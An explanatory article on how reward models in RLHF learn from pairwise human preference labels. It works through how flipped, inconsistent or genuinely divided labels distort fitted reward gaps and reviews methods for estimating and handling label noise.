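# Training reward models on noisy or inconsistent human preference labels, including optimal-transport methods

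## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what a wrong label does to it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would like better. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement because training a language model takes far more judgements than people could supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a combination of economics, philosophy and optimal control.

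The comparisons usually contain errors, because annotators tire, misread and disagree with one another, and some annotators are language models that make their own mistakes. A reward model trained on these labels learns some of the errors and passes them on to the language model it is used to train. A growing body of research tries to reduce this effect, and some of the newest methods use ideas from optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Nearly all of these methods modify or respond to the same short loss function.

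### From two answers to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that the annotator preferred (the chosen answer) and one that the annotator did not (the rejected answer). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which a language model already trained on example answers writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks one. The label records which answer the annotator preferred but not by how much, so a near tie and a large difference get the same kind of label.

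Three pairs that Wang and colleagues took from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, illustrate the range. In the first, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen answer refuses to give it. In the second, a user wants a running routine, and both replies are short questions of similar quality. In the third, a user asks how to study for a test, and the label is almost certainly wrong, since it ranks "That's a tough one" above a paragraph of sensible advice.

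To turn such picks into scores, most developers use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the difference in scores is 0, A wins 50% of the time; if it is 1, about 73%; and if it is 2.20, 90%. Adding 5 to the score of every answer changes none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

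The network that computes r usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one extra layer on top that outputs a number. Write s for the reward gap, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

L(s) = −log σ(s) = log(1 + exp(−s))

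The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero. It falls to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and rises to 3.05 at a gap of −3, where the model ranks the two answers the opposite way from the label. Differentiating gives

dL/ds = −exp(−s) / (1 + exp(−s)) = −σ(−s) = −(1 − σ(s))

Each training step therefore raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to 1 − σ(s), the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label. The model changes most on pairs where it disagrees with the label and barely changes on pairs where it already agrees.

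This works well when labels are correct, because training concentrates on the model's mistakes, but it backfires when labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their gaps for each pair. The average was 9.16 for the home address, 0.0027 for the running routine and −5.86 for the study advice. For a model with exactly those gaps, the force would be 0.0001 from the first pair, 0.499 from the second and 0.997 from the third, so the wrong label on the study advice would pull more than nine thousand times as hard as the correct label on the home address.

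### How the scores steer a language model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which involves no further training. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. This method also favors answers that the reward model scores too high by mistake, and a larger N makes it more likely that the set contains one.

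Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, receives their scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which is the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π || π₀)

In this expression, x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The objective is maximized when π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign. With β = 1, a gap of 2.20 in favor of answer A multiplies its odds over answer B by nine.

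Direct preference optimization, or DPO, inverts that solution to express the scores in terms of the language model. Up to a constant for each prompt, r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets us train the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The loss is still log(1 + exp(−s)), but s now measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The gradient has the same weight, σ(−s), so a flipped label does the same kind of harm. Researchers developed many noise remedies for DPO first, and most can be applied to reward models by redefining s as the difference between the two answers' scores.

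Learned reward models are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes training on human feedback from training on automatic checks, common in mathematics and code, and from training on rubrics, which are explicit criteria that a language model judge applies one by one. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check, while preference models apply broadly but need labels and are hard to inspect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping learned reward models, which is that some preferences are too complex to write as a rule.

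Sources from 2026 differ on how much developers still use reward models trained on comparisons for tasks that are hard to verify. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls RLHF the predominant way of aligning language models and lists GPT-6, Claude 5 and GLM-5 among the systems that rely on it. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks and had the language model itself judge answers against rubrics. This report is stronger evidence than the sentence in *CleanRM*'s introduction because it describes the developer's own pipeline, though it covers only one company. DeepSeek still used some human labels and reports good results from a minimal set of diverse annotations. Each wrong label presumably matters more in such a small set.

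### Three things that go by the name of noise

The Bradley-Terry model assumes some randomness in the labels, and this randomness should not be removed because it carries information about the gap between two answers' scores. When the gap is 1, the model predicts that annotators will pick the lower-scored answer 27% of the time. A lower rate would imply a larger gap. If annotators always picked the better answer, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would fit best.

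A label error occurs when the dataset records a preference for B but the annotator would have chosen A after reading carefully. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) list the usual causes: fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among people, and hallucination and limited ability among AI judges.

Annotators can also disagree after reading both answers carefully. In an example from *CleanRM*, one reply offers concrete help and the other offers sympathy, and both are appropriate. Pan and colleagues assume that the true preference is for practical help, so they treat the labels of annotators who pick the sympathetic reply as noise. That assumption is a choice about whose preferences the model should serve, and no number of labels can confirm it.

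A single true score is an idealisation. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obeying a few axioms, including transitivity, fit a single utility function. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that essentially none of these axioms hold for preference data. People's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular, and they have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. Below, "true preference" means what a given population would choose after reading carefully, which is enough for the arithmetic.

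### What happens when labels flip

Let p be the share of people who truly prefer A to B, and q the share of recorded labels that favour A. Label flips are symmetric if every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. They are asymmetric if the chance depends on the direction, with ε₁ the chance that a preference for A is recorded as B, and ε₀ the chance of the reverse. Asymmetry makes sense for pointwise feedback, where users label a single answer as good or bad, because they may neglect to press "like" far more often than they press it by accident. For pairs, asymmetry only makes sense if A stands for something fixed, such as the longer answer or the one on the left of the screen.

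With instance-dependent noise, the error rates can differ from one example to the next. Pan and colleagues argue in both papers that preference data have this kind of noise, and their examples are persuasive. When a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one reply says 2 PM, hardly any annotator picks the wrong reply, but annotators make more errors when the difference between replies is subtle.

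For any binary label, the observed share follows from the true one by a formula that Pan and colleagues use in *CleanRM*:

q = (1 − ε₁ − ε₀) · p + ε₀

Suppose now that 90% of people truly prefer A and that 20% of labels flip, whatever their direction. Of the 90%, four fifths come through intact, and a fifth of the remaining 10% cross over to A by mistake:

q = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If s is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss is q · log(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − q) · log(1 + exp(s)). Its derivative is σ(s) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(s) = q, or s = log(q/(1 − q)). The flipped labels reduce this gap from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, so the model still ranks A first, but by less than half the margin it would have learned from clean labels.

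The shrinkage is uneven, as the same calculation for other values of p makes plain.

| Share who truly prefer A | True gap | Share of labels for A after 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65.0% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74.0% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

However strong the preference, the share of labels for A cannot exceed 80%, so the fitted gap cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The fitted gap is about 60% of the true gap for weak preferences and less than a third of it for very strong ones. The reward model will therefore rate a mild improvement and the avoidance of a disaster as closer in value than people do.

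Best-of-N on the two answers still picks A, but the result of reinforcement learning changes. With β = 1, the odds of A over B now rise by a factor of 2.8 instead of nine. Lowering β could make up for a uniform loss of scale, but no single β restores both a reward gap of 0.24 to 0.41 and one of 1.35 to 4.60.

A flip rate of 20% is consistent with how often annotators usually agree. In the example, two annotators who label the pair independently would agree 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), and Wang and colleagues put the usual agreement in preference labelling at about 60 to 70%. Agreement at that level does not prove that a fifth of the labels are wrong, though. A would also receive 74% of the labels if nobody made errors and every annotator had a true gap of 1.05, or if 74% of people firmly preferred A and 26% firmly preferred B. The reward model fits a gap of 1.05 in all three cases. Correcting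 for flips would be right if a fifth of the labels were flipped, but if every annotator had a true gap of 1.05, it would produce a stronger preference than anyone holds.

### When the order survives, and when it does not

With symmetric flips the formula rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q lies on the same side of one half as p, and the majority of labels favors the answer that the majority of people prefer. Given enough labels, uniform flips therefore never reverse the order of two answers that annotators compare directly. But flips multiply the preferred answer's lead by 1 − 2ε, so detecting that lead in a close contest takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

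Flipped labels are more likely to reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly, because they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose a prompt has four answers. A's true score is 4.5 above C's, B's is 2.2 above D's, and D's is 2.2 above C's, so A is better than B by 0.1. If annotators label only those three pairs and 20% of the labels are flipped, the fitted gaps are 1.35, 1.05 and 1.05. B is then 2.10 above C, which puts it 0.75 above A. Reward models often depend on such indirect comparisons in practice, since they must score answers that no annotator saw.

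The reassuring result also assumes that errors average out, but each pair commonly has only one label. In their optimal-transport paper, Pan and colleagues split the expected loss on an example with error probability ρ into (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one, and conclude that ordinary training makes the model memorise errors. The split is correct, but by itself it implies only the shrinkage described above. To memorise errors, the network must also be flexible enough to fit each pair separately. For a single flipped pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in the wrong direction, so no finite gap minimises it.

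The gradient makes this worse as training goes on. If a model has reached a correct gap of 3 on every pair and 20% of the labels are flipped, each correct label contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.05 and each flipped label one of 0.95. The flipped labels therefore supply 83% of the summed magnitude. If flipped and correct pairs look alike to the network, the gaps shrink towards 1.39, where the opposing gradients cancel. If the network can tell the pairs apart, it learns the errors one by one.

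If labels are flipped more often in one direction than the other, the majority preference can be reversed even when both flip rates are below one half. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short correct answer to a long padded one. Hurried annotators record 30% of those preferences as favoring the long answer, and make no errors in the other direction. Then 18% of all labels are wrong, and the short answer gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the votes.

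Instance-dependent flips can also reverse the model's ranking of some pairs when the average flip rate is modest. In the central example, 90% of people prefer A in every pair and 20% of all labels are flipped. Suppose the flips are concentrated in a quarter of the pairs, where the worse answer is fluent, confident and wrong in a way that takes effort to notice. If 60% of labels flip there, the rate in the other three quarters is just under 7%. In those easier pairs, the better answer gets 85% of the labels and the fitted gap is 1.71. In the hard quarter, it gets 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the labels, and the fitted gap is −0.32. More labels from the same annotators only make the reversal more certain. Because the misleading pairs share these traits, the model can also learn to reward confident errors in answers it has never scored before, and best-of-N will then select those answers.

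## Estimating how many labels are unreliable

The flip rate cannot be calculated from a preference dataset alone, because the dataset doesn't contain the true preferences. The extra information needed to estimate it can come from four sources, each of which reveals errors that the others miss: a second judgement by the same annotator, judgements by other annotators, pairs with a known answer, or a classifier trained to predict the labels.

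### Asking the same person twice

The most direct test of a label's reliability is to show the annotator the same pair again after a delay, with the first choice hidden. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about their lives and one without. They rated their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them returned three days later and repeated a total of 75 comparisons.

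They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). Strong initial preferences held in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and slight ones in 17 of 29 (58.6%). A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the changes were not reversals.

A simple model turns these figures into flip rates. Suppose an annotator has a settled preference and records the opposite with probability e, independently each time. The two judgements match when both are right or both are wrong:

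agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Agreement of 68.0% gives a flip rate of e = 20%, as in the worked example above. The rate is about 15% for strong preferences and about 29% for slight ones. Switches to "about the same" raise these estimates, while annotators who remember their first choice lower them by repeating their mistakes.

The sample is also very small. Ten people supplied all 75 comparisons, and even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 79%. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. But it fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more reversals when two scores are close. The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

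Most datasets contain few exact repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched for near repeats. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of these cases (about 20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points between prompts that differed only in wording, an effect that exact repeats cannot show.

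Repeat labels also don't reveal errors that an annotator makes consistently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else by the word. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will also pass.

Inconsistent annotators may also judge differently from consistent ones, so removing them can change the majority label as well as the amount of noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of that difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

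### Asking for an explanation instead

Asking annotators to justify each choice is cheaper than bringing them back days later, but an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives little evidence that this exposes wrong picks.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, under a heading that described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants objected in writing to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

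The website recorded each choice before the swap, so the experiment produced no wrong labels, and the 91% is not a label error rate. People may also have noticed a swap without saying so. A justification that only criticised the displayed answer did not count as detection, some justifications described the answer the person had actually chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

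The result does show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence for a label. If a misclick or a software fault had recorded the wrong answer, most of these participants would apparently have defended it. Filtering out short or hasty explanations would not help much, because justifications for undetected swaps matched those for real choices in length and timing. Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they choose. Another option is to replace the explanation page with a repeat judgement, in which annotators see both answers again, unmarked and in a new order, and choose between them.

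### Several annotators per pair

A second annotator provides information even when neither annotator is fully reliable. If two people label the same pairs and make independent errors at rates a and b, then

2 · agreement − 1 = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

An agreement rate alone cannot show who is wrong, because it depends on the error rates of both sides. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If both sides were equally unreliable, each would have an error rate of about 33%. If only one side made errors, its error rate would be about 44%.

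A third annotator makes the problem solvable, because three people give three agreement rates. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three doctoral students judge the same 300 pairs. The first and second students agreed on 78.7% of pairs, the first and third on 76.7%, and the second and third on 80.0%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.573, 0.533 and 0.600. For the first student,

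(1 − 2a)² = 0.573 × 0.533 / 0.600 = 0.51, so a ≈ 14%

The same calculation gives about 10% for the second student and 13% for the third. These figures are approximate because the students could also declare a tie, while the formula covers only two outcomes.

The calculation treats any mistake that the annotators share as a correct label. Jin and colleagues also had six language models judge the pairs. The models agreed with one another about 90 to 96% of the time, but with the students only 74 to 90%. These rates could mean that the models are more careful than the students or that the models share the same biases.

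Many disagreements are about whether either response is better. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs as better, worse or the same. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other did not. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports a similar result from five annotators and 120 pairs, where 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one response. Without a "tie" option, these cases become disagreements about the winner, and an estimate based on agreement counts them as errors.

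Researchers usually report agreement after correcting for chance. Cohen's κ is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. With two equally common options, 70% agreement gives a κ of 0.4. Krippendorff's α is a related measure that handles more than two annotators. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports annotator agreement of κ = 0.27 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Such figures depend on which annotators are included. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, five annotators had an α of 0.47 after the researchers excluded a sixth, who agreed with the others less than they agreed with each other. Excluding such a person raises α whether they were careless or had different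 tastes, and agreement data cannot show which.

A dataset can have very stable averages even when its individual labels are poor. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertisements in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split the annotations into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. This supports using the averages in a benchmark, but it is little evidence that the individual labels are reliable enough to train a reward model. It also doesn't rule out a bias shared by most annotators, which would appear in both halves.

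### Check items with a known answer

Developers can mix in questions with indisputable answers and count the failures. *LLMAdBench* and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* both used such attention checks. The latter discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behaviour. Attention checks compare a label with the truth instead of with another opinion, so they can expose a mistake that every annotator makes.

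The drawback is that questions with indisputable answers are normally easy. In the earlier dataset, 60% of labels flip in a misleading quarter of the pairs and about 7% flip elsewhere. Check items that resemble the easier pairs would suggest a flip rate near 7%, though the average is 20%. A handful of checks per person also measures attention only roughly. Someone who passes 20 out of 20 could still fail as many as 14% of such items in the long run, at the 95% confidence level.

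Annotators can pass checks and rate consistently, yet still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When the two answers were identical, as a check, annotators gave the top score 46 times out of 48. When they rated some pairs again in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators (α) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity. These were ratings of similarity, not preferences, but the pattern is likely to carry over to any judgement that requires interpretation.

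A more informative set of check items is a random sample of the dataset, which experts relabel slowly, looking up facts where necessary. The sample contains hard pairs in roughly the same proportion as the full dataset, but each pair costs much more to check. If the experts overturn 20% of 200 labels, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. This method works best where facts determine the right label, because when the choice is between two tones of voice, the experts' labels are only another preference.

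### Flagging suspect labels automatically

Cleanlab, an open-source library, estimates label noise without any new judgements. Its method, confident learning, looks for labels that contradict a classifier's confident predictions. The method comes from a 2021 paper by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang.

1. Split the data into parts. Train a classifier on all parts but one, predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every answer has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
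2. Set a threshold for each label. The threshold for "good" is the average predicted probability of "good" among the answers labelled good, and likewise for "bad".
3. Count an answer as apparently good if its probability of being good reaches the good threshold, and as apparently bad if its probability of being bad reaches the bad one. If it reaches both, use the more probable label. If it reaches neither, leave it out.
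4. Put the counts in a table of recorded labels against apparent labels, and scale each row up to the full number of answers with that recorded label.
5. Take the share of answers whose two labels differ as the noise rate. Flag that many answers, starting with those where the prediction contradicts the label most strongly.

Suppose there are 500 answers with each label, and the thresholds are 0.8 for good and 0.7 for bad. An answer labelled bad with a 0.9 probability of being good counts as an apparent error. One with a 0.6 probability of being good reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted. Of the answers labelled bad, 320 look bad and 80 look good. Of those labelled good, 380 look good and 20 look bad. Only 400 of the 500 answers with each label are counted, so we multiply the counts by 1.25. That gives 100 + 25 = 125 errors among 1,000 answers, or 12.5%.

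Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends on the true label and not on the particular answer. Pan and colleagues reject that assumption for preference data, although they use Cleanlab, which implements confident learning, for their own estimates. The method also depends heavily on what the classifier can predict. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, the classifier learns to do the same, and the method may flag the correct labels that break the pattern. If the labels are hard to predict from the inputs, the method flags labels as errors throughout the dataset.

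Pan and colleagues applied Cleanlab to five public datasets, with very different results.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
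| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Taken at face value, the estimate for SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, means that nearly half its labels are wrong. But the two high estimates are for HH-RLHF and SHP, the two datasets that consist of comparisons. The other three have scores for single answers, which Pan and colleagues divided at the median into high and low. They do not explain how they prepared HH-RLHF or SHP. According to Wu, HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the 321,600 samples that Pan and colleagues report, so they almost certainly split each pair into two samples and labelled the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. SHP would need the same treatment to fit their pointwise method, though its sample count does not prove that they treated it this way.

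Splitting pairs in this way creates apparent errors where there are none. A good answer that lost to a better one gets the label "bad", and a poor answer that beat a worse one gets the label "good". The size of the effect is easy to work out in an idealised case. Suppose annotators compare randomly matched answers and never make a mistake, and the classifier knows the quality of every answer exactly. An answer that is better than a share u of all answers wins its comparison with probability u. Among winners, u averages 2/3, and by symmetry both thresholds are 2/3. Of the losers, 5/9 come from the bottom third of answers and look bad, while 1/9 come from the top third and look good. The estimated noise is

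(1/9) / (5/9 + 1/9) = 1/6

So confident learning would report that 17% of the labels are wrong in a dataset with no wrong labels.

Real classifiers have much less information about quality, which raises the estimate. If a classifier gives every answer a calibrated probability of either 0.61 or 0.39 of being the winner, both thresholds are 0.52, every answer counts, and the prediction contradicts the label 39% of the time. In this simple case, the estimated noise is just the classifier's error rate. The method would therefore return HH-RLHF's 38.97% if a classifier that saw only one answer could predict with 61% accuracy whether that answer had won. For SHP, the corresponding accuracy is 52%. Predicting a winner without seeing its opponent is hard, and the prompt doesn't help because both answers share it. Estimates this high could arise even if few or no labels were wrong.

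Other evidence does suggest that HH-RLHF is noisy. Wu found 56.1% agreement in his own experiment and cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. If both sides err equally often, these figures imply flip rates of 33% and 25%. Even those rates are probably too high, since they include near ties and differences of taste as errors. HH-RLHF may well have a high flip rate, but the 38.97% figure doesn't measure it, and the 47.77% figure for SHP is even weaker evidence. A fairer test would give the classifier both answers in random order and have it predict which one the annotator chose. This would avoid flagging good answers just because they lost to better ones, though it would still flag near ties.

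### A scoring bug in UltraFeedback

Some wrong labels come from software. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset in which GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also wrote a critique with an overall score. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the developers of the Zephyr language model used the overall score to decide which answers to prefer.

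Argilla, which makes annotation software, was preparing the same data for its own model. It sorted the preferred answers by score and read the ones at the top. Some had the highest possible score, 10, next to a highly negative critique. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and soon narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. It found the error by comparing two fields in the same record that should agree, the score and the critique. Asking GPT-4 for a second critique would have confirmed the first one and left the faulty score in place, unless someone compared the two.

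Argilla stopped ranking UltraFeedback answers by their overall score and used their separate ratings instead, and it attributes the changes in preferred answers to that decision. Wu writes that corrected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, which makes the bug sound much larger than it was. GPT-4 had supplied both the overall scores and the separate ratings, so choosing between them changed many more labels than the bug did.

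## Telling mistakes from genuine disagreement

The faulty UltraFeedback scores were clearly errors because they contradicted the critiques stored with them. Most suspect labels contradict only what other people chose, so a developer has to decide whether they are mistakes or genuine disagreement before cleaning the data.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar pairs with one label each, and 700 of the labels favor the longer answer. If everyone prefers the longer answer and 30% of the labels are wrong, deleting the 300 labels that favor the shorter one repairs the dataset. If 30% of people actually prefer shorter answers, deleting those labels removes their preference from the dataset, and the fitted reward gap between longer and shorter answers, which should be log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, grows without limit. The labels look the same in both cases. Any method that treats departure from the majority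 as a sign of error assumes the first case, including optimal-transport filters that treat a label as less reliable when it differs from the labels of similar answers.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses "human label variation" for differences that come from ambiguous tasks and subjective judgement. Better annotator training can remove errors, but not this variation. Vote counts alone rarely show whether a disagreement reflects an error or genuine variation. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues for preserving dissent but concedes that a 2–1 split could come from one annotator misreading the post.

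Some evidence suggests that dissenting labels are worth keeping. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings. Training on every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, against 0.158 for majority ratings and 0.039 for unanimous ones. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, which could explain part of the gap. But averaging the ratings, which leaves only one label per answer, still lowered the score by 0.229.

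### Why annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose public versions had only merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the two scores in each pair. They also restored pairs that the public HelpSteer2 leaves out because annotators disagreed too much.

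"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into four classes. Some pairs had several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

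| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
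| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model answered in 356 words and another in 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer described the server and the other displayed a command prompt, and either fits the request.

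Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the errors in the table are faults in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, and there is no row for annotators who misread or misclicked. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* nevertheless cites the study as showing that fewer than 25% of the splits are pure annotation error. Zhang and colleagues also inferred the causes from the text of the pairs, so a pair whose answers differ greatly in length will look like a dispute about length even if one annotator wasn't paying attention. The study does establish that most splits have a reasonable explanation, so a developer shouldn't assume they are noise.

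### How standard reward models score contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged 1-to-5 scores, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most saw a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

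Training on every label instead of the majority choice made Bradley-Terry models less confident overall, but no better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave the preferred response in agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

AI judges also pick a winner about as often when annotators disagree as when they agree. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. A developer who replaces several annotators with one such judge will get a dataset that shows no disagreement, even where people would disagree about the answers.

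### Training on a 3–2 vote

The simplest way to keep a disagreement is to train on the vote share. Say five annotators compare A and B, and three choose A. Majority voting records a win for A, and training on this pair then widens the gap however large it already is. A soft label uses the share, 0.6, as the target. With s as A's score minus B's, that gives

L(s) = 0.6 · log(1 + exp(−s)) + 0.4 · log(1 + exp(s))

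As in the earlier calculation for flipped labels, the loss with a soft label is lowest where σ(s) equals the share, here 0.6, which gives a score gap of s = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. At a gap of 0, both labels widen the gap, with a gradient of size 0.5 for the hard label and 0.1 for the soft label. At a gap of 2, the hard label still widens the gap, with a gradient of size 0.12, while the soft label narrows it, with a gradient of size 0.28.

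Across many similar pairs, hard labels from majority voting exaggerate the preference, but they don't make the fitted reward gap infinite, because some panels' majorities favor the less popular answer. If 60% of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair, a panel of five picks it 68% of the time, and the fitted gap is 0.77 instead of 0.41.

Majority voting can also repair errors. In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip, A gets 74% of individual votes but wins the majority in 89% of five-person panels. The fitted gap is then 2.05, close to the true 2.20, while soft labels give 1.05. The match is this close only because the panels happen to have five people, but in general majority voting helps when dissent comes from labeling errors and distorts the fitted gap when people really disagree.

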